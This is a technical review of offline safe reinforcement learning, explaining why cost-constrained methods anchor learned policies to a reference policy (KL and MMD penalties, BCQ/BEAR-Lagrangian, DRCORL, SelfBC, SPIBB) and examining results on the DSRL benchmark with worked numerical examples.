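# Reference policies in offline safe reinforcement learning: why cost-constrained methods need one and when it is hard to recover from data

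## The problem: learning under a cost budget from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent observes a state (a car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, say), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its goal is to maximize the total reward over the long run. The rule it uses to choose actions is called a policy. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking, and the total cost must stay under a limit. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also learn entirely from a fixed set of past records, without acting in the environment. Driving, robotics and industrial control are the usual examples, because learning by trial and error there would cause collisions and break equipment.

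Most methods keep the new policy close to a reference policy, or compare it with one, because estimates of reward and cost are most reliable for behaviour that appears in the dataset. The reference is usually the policy that generated the data. That policy is often no longer available, so the learner has to estimate it from the same dataset.

### Reward, cost and the budget

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities with which one state follows another, a reward function r(s, a) and a cost function c(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A cost budget κ, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur, completes the problem. Writing π(a | s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, the task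 is to find the π that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ κ.

The expectation E averages over the trajectories, or complete runs, that π generates. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) uses this form. Other papers drop the discount and add up the raw cost of an episode of fixed length. The two versions can give different results. For example, with γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 adds about 5% of its cost to the discounted total.

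Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and maximising the difference would be simpler, but nobody knows the right weight before solving the problem. A weight that keeps a car within budget on an empty road may be too weak in traffic. Many algorithms, called Lagrangian methods, do use such a weight but adjust it during training until the constraint holds. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of the expected-cost formulation partly to how easily it combines with these methods. Reward and cost also serve different purposes, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025), because reward ranks the feasible policies while cost determines whether a policy is feasible.

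*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that errors in estimating reward and cost therefore have different consequences. If a learner overestimates the reward of every policy by 5, it still ranks them in the same order. But it has to compare cost with a fixed budget. If the budget is 10, a learner that underestimates every cost by 2 will accept a policy whose true cost is 11, and one that overestimates every cost by 2 will reject a policy whose true cost is 9.

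### What the learner has, and what it cannot do

An offline dataset is a list of records (s, a, r, c, s′), each giving the state, the action taken there, the reward, the cost, and the next state. One record might describe a car closing on a slow lorry, the driver braking, a small reward for progress, a cost of 0, and the car two metres further on at a lower speed. The action in the record, here braking, is the logged action. An action is unseen at a state if the dataset has few or no examples of it there, as might be the case for swerving onto the hard shoulder.

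In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action's value will sooner or later take that action, observe the result and correct the estimate. An offline learner cannot try actions, so it lacks this correction, as Xu and colleagues stress. A policy trained to maximise estimated value then tends to choose actions whose values the learner has overestimated, and these are often actions that don't appear in the dataset.

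### Policies and critics

The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the logged actions. If states repeat exactly, one can read it off by counting, and Xu and colleagues define the empirical behaviour policy in this way:

β(a | s) = (number of records with state s and action a) / (number of records with state s).

Suppose the lorry state occurs ten times in the data, with seven drivers braking and three overtaking. Then β gives braking a probability of 0.7, overtaking 0.3 and swerving 0.

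Behaviour cloning estimates β by supervised learning, and the policy it returns is called the clone. The usual procedure fits a neural network π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, by minimising the average of −log π_θ(a | s) over the records, so the network assigns high probability to the logged actions. At the lorry state, this average is lowest when the probabilities are exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Counting fails on most realistic problems because a state may be a list of dozens or hundreds of measurements that never recurs exactly, so the network has to generalise from similar states. Su and colleagues train with the same loss but give their network extra inputs, including the reward and cost still to come.

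A reference policy, π_ref, is any policy that a method keeps the learned policy close to or compares it with. Methods often keep the two close by adding a second constraint, D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between two probability distributions and ε is a tolerance. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states the offline safe problem with this constraint and uses the behaviour policy as the reference. The reference can also be a different policy. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a guarantee of improvement over any reference policy, including the behaviour policy.

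To judge a policy without running it, most methods learn two functions from the records. The reward critic Q_r(s, a) predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on; the cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost. Each has to agree with itself from one step to the next:

Q_r(s, a) = r + γ E[ Q_r(s′, a′) ]  and  Q_c(s, a) = c + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ].

The record supplies s, a, r, c and s′, but the next action a′ comes from π, the policy being trained. If π selects an action at s′ that does not appear there in the data, the right-hand side includes a guess, which the update passes back to the estimate for the earlier state s.

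### Occupancy, density ratio and coverage

A policy determines both what an agent does in a state and which states it reaches. The occupancy of π captures the two together as the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected discounted cost is then the occupancy-weighted average of c, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a policy that spends 0.5% of its discounted time in pairs with cost 1, and the rest in pairs with cost 0, has an expected discounted cost of 0.5.

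The density ratio w_π(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a) divides this occupancy by the data distribution d_D at the same pair. If overtaking the lorry makes up 1% of the records and a new policy would spend 5% of its time doing it, the ratio is 5, so each of those records has to count five times. If the records contain no overtaking, the ratio is infinite and reweighting the data cannot help.

Coverage describes how well the data represent the state-action pairs that a policy visits. A common measure is the largest value of w_π(s, a), with small values meaning good coverage. Coverage is specific to a policy, so a dataset of cautious driving may cover cautious policies well and fast ones hardly at all. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic* assumes coverage for a single policy, which is a much weaker assumption than good coverage of every policy the learner might consider.

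### Three meanings of "safe"

The constraint above limits average cost. Two stricter claims are also called safety, and bounding the average does not establish either. The table checks two policies against all three claims, with a budget of 10 and no discounting. Policy A has zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the remaining 10%. Policy B has a cost of exactly 8 in every episode, incurred one unit at a time.

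| Claim | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost within budget | E[total cost] ≤ 10 | holds (the average is 10) | holds |
| Each trajectory within budget | Pr(total cost ≤ 10) = 1 | fails | holds |
| No violation at any step | cost = 0 at every step, with probability 1 | fails | fails |

The conditions grow stricter down the table, and a policy that meets one also meets those above it. *Saute RL* (2022), which deals with the per-trajectory condition, calls it much stronger than the condition on average cost. Wachi and colleagues connect the per-trajectory condition to the per-step one by tracking the remaining budget. A trajectory stays within budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds what remains. They also note that policies meeting stricter conditions usually earn lower reward.

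Whether a limit on expected cost is appropriate depends on the harm. An average may describe wear on a machine fairly well, but it suits collisions badly. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. One release in the wrong place ruins the task, whatever the average over other runs. Expected cost is also averaged over starting states, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) objects that constraining it can therefore leave certain states unsafe. A policy that always fails from one rare starting position may still satisfy the constraint.

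Most offline work constrains only the average cost. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, five of the six representative offline methods use the expected-cost constraint. Some newer methods aim for safety at every step. Keswani and colleagues, for instance, classify a state as feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from there, and train the agent differently on feasible and infeasible states. But they estimate this classification from data, so training for per-step safety does not guarantee it.

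### DSRL, the standard benchmark

Most of the experimental evidence in this field comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection that Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It follows the format of D4RL (Fu, 2020), an earlier benchmark for offline learning from reward alone, and adds an entry for cost. DSRL holds more than 75,000 trajectories for 38 simulated tasks. Twenty-one of the tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, where simple robots navigate among hazards or run under a speed limit, and eight come from Bullet Safety Gym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding incur cost.

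The team collected the robot-task data with seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms that learn by acting in the simulator: Constrained Policy Optimization, a related first-order method called FOCOPS, Lagrangian versions of four standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO, DDPG and SAC), and CVPO, which is based on variational inference. They gradually raised or lowered the cost threshold while the agents trained, and kept the agents' actions fairly random to vary the data. The paper does not list these thresholds, but refers readers to the released code for the training configurations. For the MetaDrive data, the cars instead followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for keeping distance in traffic, with settings that ranged from timid to aggressive.

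Each dataset therefore comes from many policies. Liu and colleagues merged the output of different algorithms, settings and thresholds for each task, and they describe this as collecting from "a mixture of experts". The records do not show which policy produced which trajectory. Their seven fields are the observation, the next observation, the action, the reward, the cost and two markers for the end of an episode. None gives the collecting policy's probability of choosing the action, so a method that uses this probability has to estimate it.

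The team then plotted every trajectory on a plane of total cost against total reward and used a density filter to remove trajectories from crowded regions. The Constrained Decision Transformer paper, by largely the same team, describes a simple filter of this type that divides the plane into cells, keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen trajectories in each and discards the rest. Thinning prevents one kind of behaviour from dominating the data. Because it selects trajectories by their total cost and reward, it also changes how often each action appears, so counting actions in a DSRL dataset gives a behaviour policy that no agent ever ran.

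Researchers can make the datasets harder with further filters. One reduces the number of trajectories. Another removes chosen regions of the cost-reward plane. For example, deleting high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half leaves a "tempting" dataset in which high reward mostly comes with high cost. A third relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward to imitate faulty records.

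Scoring uses two normalised quantities. For a policy with average total reward R and average total cost C,

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)  and  normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε).

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards observed for the task, and they stay the same when a filter changes the dataset. The small number ε only prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. The paper's formula multiplies the reward score by 100, but its result tables use a scale where 1 is the observed maximum. A normalised cost above 1 violates the budget. In the 2023 results, a clone trained on all the data for the HalfCheetahVelocity task, in which a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit, scored 0.97 on reward, close to the observed maximum, but its cost was 13.1 times the budget.

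The evaluation budgets are 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium. Later papers, including *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), use the same budgets. They are much harder to meet on some tasks than others. In the CarRun task of Bullet Safety Gym, the highest recorded trajectory cost is 40, so every trajectory in the dataset is already safe under the loosest budget. In the harder CarCircle task of Safety Gymnasium, recorded costs reach 400, twenty times the tightest budget.

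Published scores usually average over the three budgets, three training runs and 20 test episodes per run, which can hide violations. A method with costs of 14, 18 and 20 under budgets of 10, 20 and 40 has normalised costs of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.93, below the limit of 1, so the table will list the method as safe even though it exceeded the tightest budget by 40%. Recent results on DSRL are far better than those of 2023. Su and colleagues report meeting the constraint on 35 of the 38 tasks, and Keswani and colleagues report meeting it on every task they evaluated. Averaged scores like these estimate expected cost, but they don't show how many individual episodes went over budget or by how much.

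## What the reference policy does

A reference policy can keep the learned policy on actions that the critics can score, propose candidate actions, set a baseline for reward and cost, and make guarantees possible when the data covers it. These four uses have different requirements. For example, proposing candidates only requires a model that can sample actions, while some penalties require the probability of each action.

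### Keeping the policy on actions that the critics can score

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, to measure the distance from the behaviour policy. The full problem is then:

maximise J_r(π)  subject to  J_c(π) ≤ κ  and  D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε.

This is the behaviour-regularised objective, where J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of π, and π_ref is the behaviour policy. Algorithms usually replace the limit on divergence with a penalty, maximising reward minus α times the divergence. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the reference.

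Tying the learner to the reference policy matters more when there is a cost budget. The learner already favours actions whose reward it has overestimated. With a budget, it also rejects actions whose predicted cost is over the limit, so the unseen actions that remain are disproportionately ones whose cost it has underestimated. The table gives a one-step example with a budget of 0.1. The predictions are correct for the logged actions A and B but wrong for the unseen action C.

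| Action | In the data | True reward | True cost | Predicted reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | yes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | no | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

According to the predictions, all three actions are within budget and C has the highest reward, so the learner picks C. It receives a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 1.0, which is ten times the budget. In a problem without costs, the same mistake would only have meant receiving 0.2 less reward than A gives.

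A Lagrange multiplier λ, the adjustable weight that Lagrangian methods put on cost, does not help. It rises only when predicted cost exceeds the budget, and C's predicted cost of 0.05 is under the budget, so λ falls to zero. Even a high λ would not make the learner prefer A, because C has a better predicted reward and cost than A. The learner would prefer B to C only if λ rose above 14, and nothing in the procedure raises it that far. Restricting the choice to logged actions removes C and leaves A, the best of the three.

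This can happen even when each prediction is unbiased because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the minimum of several noisy cost estimates is too low on average. Suppose ten unseen actions each have a true cost of 0.2, and each prediction is independently 0.15 too high or too low with equal probability. The chance that at least one action appears to cost only 0.05 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Keswani and colleagues describe the same effect for per-step safety, where minimising the predicted hazard over all possible actions, including unseen ones, makes the hazard look smaller than it is.

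### What each direction of the KL divergence forbids

At a given state, the divergence in the objective is

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a | s) log[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ],

with the sum running over actions. Swapping the two policies gives a different number. At the lorry state of the previous section, the behaviour policy β brakes with probability 0.7, overtakes with probability 0.3 and never swerves. The table compares three policies with it, using natural logarithms.

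| Learned policy π | D_KL(π ‖ β) | D_KL(β ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes | 0.36 | infinite |
| Always overtakes | 1.20 | infinite |
| Brakes 60%, overtakes 30%, swerves 10% | infinite | 0.11 |

D_KL(π ‖ β) averages over the actions that the learned policy π takes. It is infinite if π takes any action that the behaviour policy β never takes, but it can stay finite if π drops some of the logged actions. D_KL(β ‖ π) averages over the logged actions, so it is infinite if π drops any of them, but it can stay finite if π adds new ones. Behaviour cloning minimises D_KL(β ‖ π), because its loss averages −log π over the logged actions.

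Excluding unseen actions matters most for safety, so D_KL(π ‖ β) is the better choice. Guo and colleagues use it, although they note that it is harder to optimise. Their learned policy is a Gaussian, which has a single peak, so minimising D_KL(β ‖ π) instead would spread that peak over all the logged behaviours and the gaps between them.

The penalised objective has an exact solution at each state if the critic is held fixed:

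π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp( Q_r(s, a) / α ).

The solution multiplies the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with predicted reward. An action with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, however high its predicted reward. But the learner usually has only a clone, which may assign a little probability to actions outside the data. Suppose a clone gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. With α = 1, the solution chooses C 1.6% of the time and the expected cost is about 0.075, within the budget. With α = 0.1, it chooses C 28% of the time and the expected cost is about 0.36, more than three times the budget. Predicted cost stays below 0.1 in both cases, so a Lagrange multiplier would again remain at zero.

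A hard threshold avoids this amplification. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes an earlier method that samples random actions at each logged state and computes the clone's probability density for each action. If the density falls below a threshold, the method labels the state that follows as out of distribution. It then trains a safety filter, which overrides a controller's unsafe commands, to avoid such states. The threshold applies however high the predicted reward, but somebody has to choose it, and a high threshold also excludes rare logged actions.

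### BEAR-Lagrangian: a penalty on leaving the support

The KL penalty also discourages changes in how often the policy takes logged actions. A policy that always overtakes has a divergence of 1.20, even though 30% of the records show overtaking. In 2019, Kumar, Fu and colleagues designed BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to restrict the policy mainly to the support of the data, meaning the actions that the behaviour policy takes with reasonable probability. BEAR was meant to leave the policy freer to choose among those actions.

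BEAR first fits a generative model to the logged actions. At each state, it then draws a handful of actions from this clone and a handful from the learned policy, and compares the two sets with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′).

Here x denotes the clone's actions, y the learned policy's, and k a similarity function that is close to 1 for nearly identical actions and close to 0 for distant ones. If the learned policy's actions are far from all the clone's, the middle term is near zero, so the discrepancy is large. The policy update raises predicted reward while a multiplier penalises any discrepancy above a small tolerance. Differences in how often the two policies choose each action still count in principle, but with few samples and some tolerance they matter less than actions far outside the data.

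BEAR-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a second multiplier λ, so the update raises Q_r − λQ_c. The multiplier λ rises when predicted cost exceeds the budget, while the discrepancy multiplier rises when the policy's actions differ too much from the clone's. In the worked example, only the discrepancy multiplier can exclude C.

### BCQ-Lagrangian: choosing among proposed actions

A method can also build the tie into the way it generates actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup did this in 2019 with BCQ, or batch-constrained Q-learning. BCQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that turns a state and some random noise into an action resembling those logged in similar states. To act, it draws several candidates aᵢ from this generator G, adjusts each slightly with a second network ξ, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward:

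a* = the adjusted candidate aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the largest Q_r,  where aᵢ ~ G(s) and |ξ| ≤ Φ.

The fixed bound Φ keeps every adjustment small. BCQ uses the same procedure to pick the next action a′ when it updates the critic, so the critic mostly evaluates actions close to logged ones. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and trains the adjustments to raise Q_r − λQ_c, where λ increases when predicted cost exceeds the budget.

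This use of the reference requires only samples. The number of candidates controls how closely the learner follows the reference. If G produces action C 1% of the time, ten draws include C in about 10% of cases, and a critic that ranks by predicted reward then selects it. The expected cost rises to about 0.19, almost twice the budget. With 100 draws, C appears 63% of the time. Drawing more candidates therefore makes the learner more likely to find both good logged actions and the generator's mistakes.

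Keswani and colleagues narrow the range of candidate actions as the current state becomes more dangerous. They too use a variational autoencoder, but they train it with critics as well as by imitation, so it is no longer a pure clone. Its loss favors actions close to the logged one. It also rewards predicted reward in states that seem feasible and penalizes predicted hazard in states that don't. At run time, the hazard estimate sets the scale of the random noise. An estimate of −1, meaning that no violation is in reach, gives the full scale of 1, and an estimate of −0.3 gives 0.3. Near a violation, the scale drops to a small minimum, so the candidates cluster around the generator's most typical action, and the critics filter what remains. Staying close to the typical action in dangerous states helps only if that action is a good one.

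### A diffusion model as the reference

Guo and colleagues call their method DRCORL, for diffusion-regularised constrained offline reinforcement learning, and later presented it at NeurIPS 2025 as *Don't Trade Off Safety*. DRCORL first clones the behaviour policy with a diffusion model. Training mixes each logged action with random noise, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action and the state. The trained network μ can generate actions by removing noise step by step. It also supplies the score, ∇ₐ log μ(a | s), which gives the direction to change an action to make it more likely under the clone.

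Generating an action takes ten or more denoising steps, which is slow for a controller. DRCORL therefore trains a separate Gaussian policy and uses the diffusion model only for its score. When the aim is to improve reward, each update moves the policy's actions along

∇ₐ Q_r(s, a) + α ∇ₐ log μ(a | s).

The first term points towards higher predicted reward and the second towards actions that are common in the data. When the aim is to reduce cost, −∇ₐ Q_c(s, a) replaces the first term.

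DRCORL chooses each update's aim by comparing predicted cost with the budget. It trains four cost critics and uses their mean plus two standard deviations, so disagreement among them raises the estimate. The method sets a band around the budget that starts at 20% either side and narrows during training. If the estimate is below the band, the update improves reward, and if it is above, the update reduces cost. Within the band, the method averages the two update directions. If the angle between them is at least 90 degrees, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other.

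In the preprint, DRCORL meets a budget of 10 on all four tasks, with normalised rewards from 0.68 to 0.88. The conference slides for *Don't Trade Off Safety* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extend the comparison to 11 DSRL tasks. The table shows normalised reward / normalised cost for five of them, and its last row gives the count for all 11. The safe clone is trained by ordinary behaviour cloning on only the low-cost trajectories.

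| Task | Safe clone | BCQ-Lagrangian | BEAR-Lagrangian | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 3.27 | 0.71 / 4.45 | 0.91 / 0.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.60 / 3.15 | 0.65 / 10.80 | 0.80 / 12.33 | 0.82 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.94 / 0.71 | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.95 / 104.45 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.21 / 1.50 | 0.81 / 14.91 | 0.26 / 124.05 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.97 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 7.43 | 0.99 / 0.30 |
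| Tasks within budget | 7 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The safe clone meets the cost budget more often than either Lagrangian method, although it has no critics. It is trained on different data, which suggests that the choice of reference can matter as much as the method built around it. A policy that stays close to a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour will tend to reproduce some of the unsafe behaviour.

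Some of the baseline scores look doubtful, however. The preprint gives the same score of about 124 for BEAR-Lagrangian on HopperVelocity. With a budget of 10, that would be a total cost of about 1,240 over a 1,000-step episode, which exceeds the task's maximum of 1 per step. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) also tests BCQ-Lagrangian, and its results differ from those in the slides on all four tasks that the two comparisons share. It reports a normalised cost of 2.51 on CarRun, a clear violation, compared with 0.00 in the slides. On PointCircle1 it reports 1.06, compared with 8.13 in the slides. A difference in budgets cannot explain both gaps, because they go in opposite directions. The exact margins between methods therefore deserve little weight.

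These results also do not isolate the effect of the diffusion regulariser. The preprint's ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, vary the budget and the schedule for α but never remove the regulariser. On HalfCheetahVelocity, DRCORL stayed within budgets of 10, 20 and 30. The best of three schedules for α gradually weakened the regulariser during training, with 1/α growing as the square root of the epoch number. DRCORL's pessimistic cost critics and its rule for combining updates could account for much of its safety. The convergence proof does not show the regulariser's effect either, because Guo and colleagues drop the KL term from it to keep the updates tractable.

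### A baseline for reward and cost

The third job is to provide a point of comparison. The behaviour policy is the only policy whose average cost the learner can calculate directly from the data, by averaging the total cost of each trajectory. If the logged drives have an average cost of 8 and the budget is 10, the learner only has to show that its changes add no more than 2.

Guo and colleagues bound the added cost in terms of the distance between the two policies:

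J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_ref) + (c_max + γ ε_adv) √(2ε) / (1 − γ)².

Here c_max is the largest cost of a single step, ε_adv measures how much the reference's actions would change the cost of π, and ε limits the KL divergence at every state in both directions. The formula supports a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a policy near the behaviour policy is at least as safe. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, but ε = 0.01 gives an allowance of about 1,400 even without the ε_adv term. The bound is informative only when ε is below 0.00005, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Matching the behaviour policy's cost is also not enough if that policy is far over budget.

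The baseline can also be a policy other than the one that collected the data. Kushwaha and colleagues train a diffusion model directly as the policy, with a loss that combines cloning, predicted reward and a penalty on predicted cost above the budget. To prove safety, they assume that some reference policy π₀ meets the budget, both in truth and according to the cost critics. The bound on how far the learned policy can exceed the budget includes the term L(π₀)/λ, where L(π₀) is the cloning loss of π₀ and λ is the weight of the cost penalty. If safe behaviour is rare in the data, π₀ fits the data poorly, so L(π₀) is large and the guarantee weakens. A larger λ offsets this but may lower reward.

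### Coverage makes guarantees possible

A guarantee has to connect the critics' accuracy on the data with their accuracy on the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. Coverage provides the connection. If the density ratio w_π(s, a) never exceeds a constant K, then

average critic error under π ≤ K × average critic error on the data.

If the cost critic is off by 0.01 on average over the records and K = 5, it is off by at most 0.05 on average over the pairs that π visits. If π takes actions that the data lack, K is infinite, and the critic's accuracy on the records puts no limit on its error for those actions.

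The behaviour policy is the natural starting point because its density ratio is 1 when the data come directly from it. Keeping the learned policy close to it limits K, but a constraint that looks tight at each state can still allow a large change in which trajectories occur, because small changes compound over time. If a policy is 10% more likely than the reference to choose the logged action at each of 20 successive steps, the whole sequence becomes about 6.7 times as likely (1.1²⁰).

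Kushwaha and colleagues assume one constant K for every policy their method could learn, which is stronger than assuming coverage of a single policy. K doesn't appear in their final safety bound because they also assume that the critics' errors are bounded at every state-action pair, including those absent from the data. The prediction for action C in the worked example shows how demanding this second assumption is.

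### Poor references, and how to move away from them

Keeping the learned policy close to poor data can prevent it from improving, and with a cost constraint it can make the problem impossible to solve. Suppose that at some state, 90% of the records show action A, which has a cost of 1.0, and 10% show action B, which has no cost. With ε = 0.5, the learned policy can raise B's share to only about 50%. Its expected cost is about 0.5, five times the budget of 0.1. To meet the budget, B's share has to reach 90%, which needs an ε of at least 1.76. With a smaller ε, no policy satisfies both constraints, and more accurate critics would not change that.

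In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off in tasks without costs. They used TD3+BC, a simple offline method that maximises predicted reward minus a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one, and trained it with different penalty weights. As they lowered the weight, the policies moved steadily further from the data, and scores rose at first and then fell. High weights gave stable training but policies much like the behaviour policy, while low weights often led to collapse. This is more direct evidence for tying the policy to the data than the DRCORL ablations offer, although it concerns only reward.

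The simplest remedy is to loosen the policy's tie to the reference gradually, as DRCORL does on a schedule. Another is to change the reference by giving better trajectories more weight, or by discarding the unsafe ones as the safe clone does. Liu, Bai and colleagues show that when the policy outputs a single action and the penalty is a squared distance, weighting the logged actions amounts to pulling the policy towards their weighted average. That average may be an action that nobody took, such as driving straight at an obstacle when half the drivers passed on the left and half on the right.

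SelfBC lets the reference move. It begins with a policy from an existing method that stays close to the data, and then updates the reference's parameters θ_ref towards those of the learned policy, θ:

θ_ref ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ_ref,

with τ close to zero. The penalty applies to the distance from this moving reference, so each change is small but the total movement can be large. In their theoretical analysis, the reference improves almost monotonically. They also report the best results among methods of this type on the robot-locomotion tasks of D4RL, especially on data from non-expert policies.

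Their experiments have no cost constraint, and a budget makes a moving reference riskier. The critics still learn from the same records, so as the reference drifts away from logged actions, it stops excluding actions like C. The resulting mistakes lower the score in a task with only rewards, but under a budget they can cause violations that the cost critic does not predict. A constrained version would therefore need other protection against underestimated costs, such as the pessimistic critics in DRCORL.

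## Guarantees measured against a reference policy

Someone who already runs a working policy may care less about finding the best possible replacement than about not making things worse. Research on safe policy improvement turns this into a condition on the learned policy π. It has to perform at least as well as the existing policy, up to a tolerance ζ and with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr[ J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π_ref) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

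This literature calls the existing policy the baseline and usually assumes that it also collected the data. Unlike in the three claims in the first section, "safe" here concerns only reward, so a policy can be safe in this sense and still exceed a cost budget. Later work added costs, first for problems with few enough states to count visits to each one, then for larger problems that need critics.

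### SPIBB: copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a simple way to meet the condition. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset. If the count is below a threshold N, the learned policy copies the baseline's probability for that action:

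π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s)  whenever the count of (s, a) is below N.

The method then gives all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the baseline brakes 68% of the time at some state, overtakes 30% and swerves 2%, and that 1,000 visits produced 680, 300 and 20 records of these actions. With N = 50, the learned policy still swerves 2% of the time, and the other 98% goes to either braking or overtaking, whichever has the higher estimated value. Twenty records give little information about swerving, but a mistaken estimate of its value cannot make the learned policy swerve more often.

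SPIBB therefore needs the baseline's probabilities for rare actions, which are the hardest ones to estimate from data. Laroche and colleagues assume access to the baseline itself. They prove that SPIBB meets the condition with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N) log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − estimated improvement,

where V_max is the largest possible return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated improvement is the learned policy's gain over the baseline in a model built from the dataset's statistics. An earlier bound of this type depended on the rarest pair in the dataset and was useless in all their experiments. In SPIBB's bound, the user chooses N. A larger N makes the first term smaller but leaves less room to improve on the baseline.

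The bound is still very loose. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and V_max = 1, the first term falls to 0.1 only when N reaches about 33 million. Support for the thresholds used in practice comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets per test, on problems that included a grid of this size, and measured mean performance and performance in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB beat the existing algorithms on both measures. A variant that may lower the probability of a rare action, but never raise it above the baseline's, has no such proof, yet it was even safer in their experiments and scored higher in most of them. This suggests that most of the danger comes from taking rarely recorded actions more often than the baseline does.

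A fixed threshold treats 49 records and 51 records very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an allowance for change at each state:

Σ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π_ref(a | s)| ≤ ε.

The error bound e(s, a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. In the example, it is about 5.8 times as large for swerving as for braking, so a change in swerving uses up the allowance 5.8 times as fast. The proof also requires the policy's estimated advantage over the baseline to be nonnegative in every state. This advantage is the average gain from letting π choose the next action and following the baseline afterwards. Under both requirements, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value falls short of the baseline's by at most εV_max/(1 − γ) in every state. This guarantee is also conservative.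 Limiting the shortfall to 0.1 with the same numbers as before requires ε = 0.005, which allows the policy to move only 1.3 percentage points of probability between braking and overtaking.

### Protecting cost as well as reward

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the method to several objectives and treat a cost as a negative reward. The user gives each objective a weight, and the method maximises the weighted sum at each state. It keeps the allowance of Nadjahi and colleagues and adds one constraint for each objective k:

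Σ π(a | s) A_k(s, a) ≥ 0,

where A_k(s, a) is the estimated advantage of action a over the baseline on that objective. These constraints are necessary because a weighted sum can improve while one of its parts gets worse. In the one-step example of the previous section, moving from action B to action A raises reward by 0.4 and cost by 0.1. With equal weights, the sum rises by 0.3, so the weights alone would favour the change. The constraint on cost blocks it.

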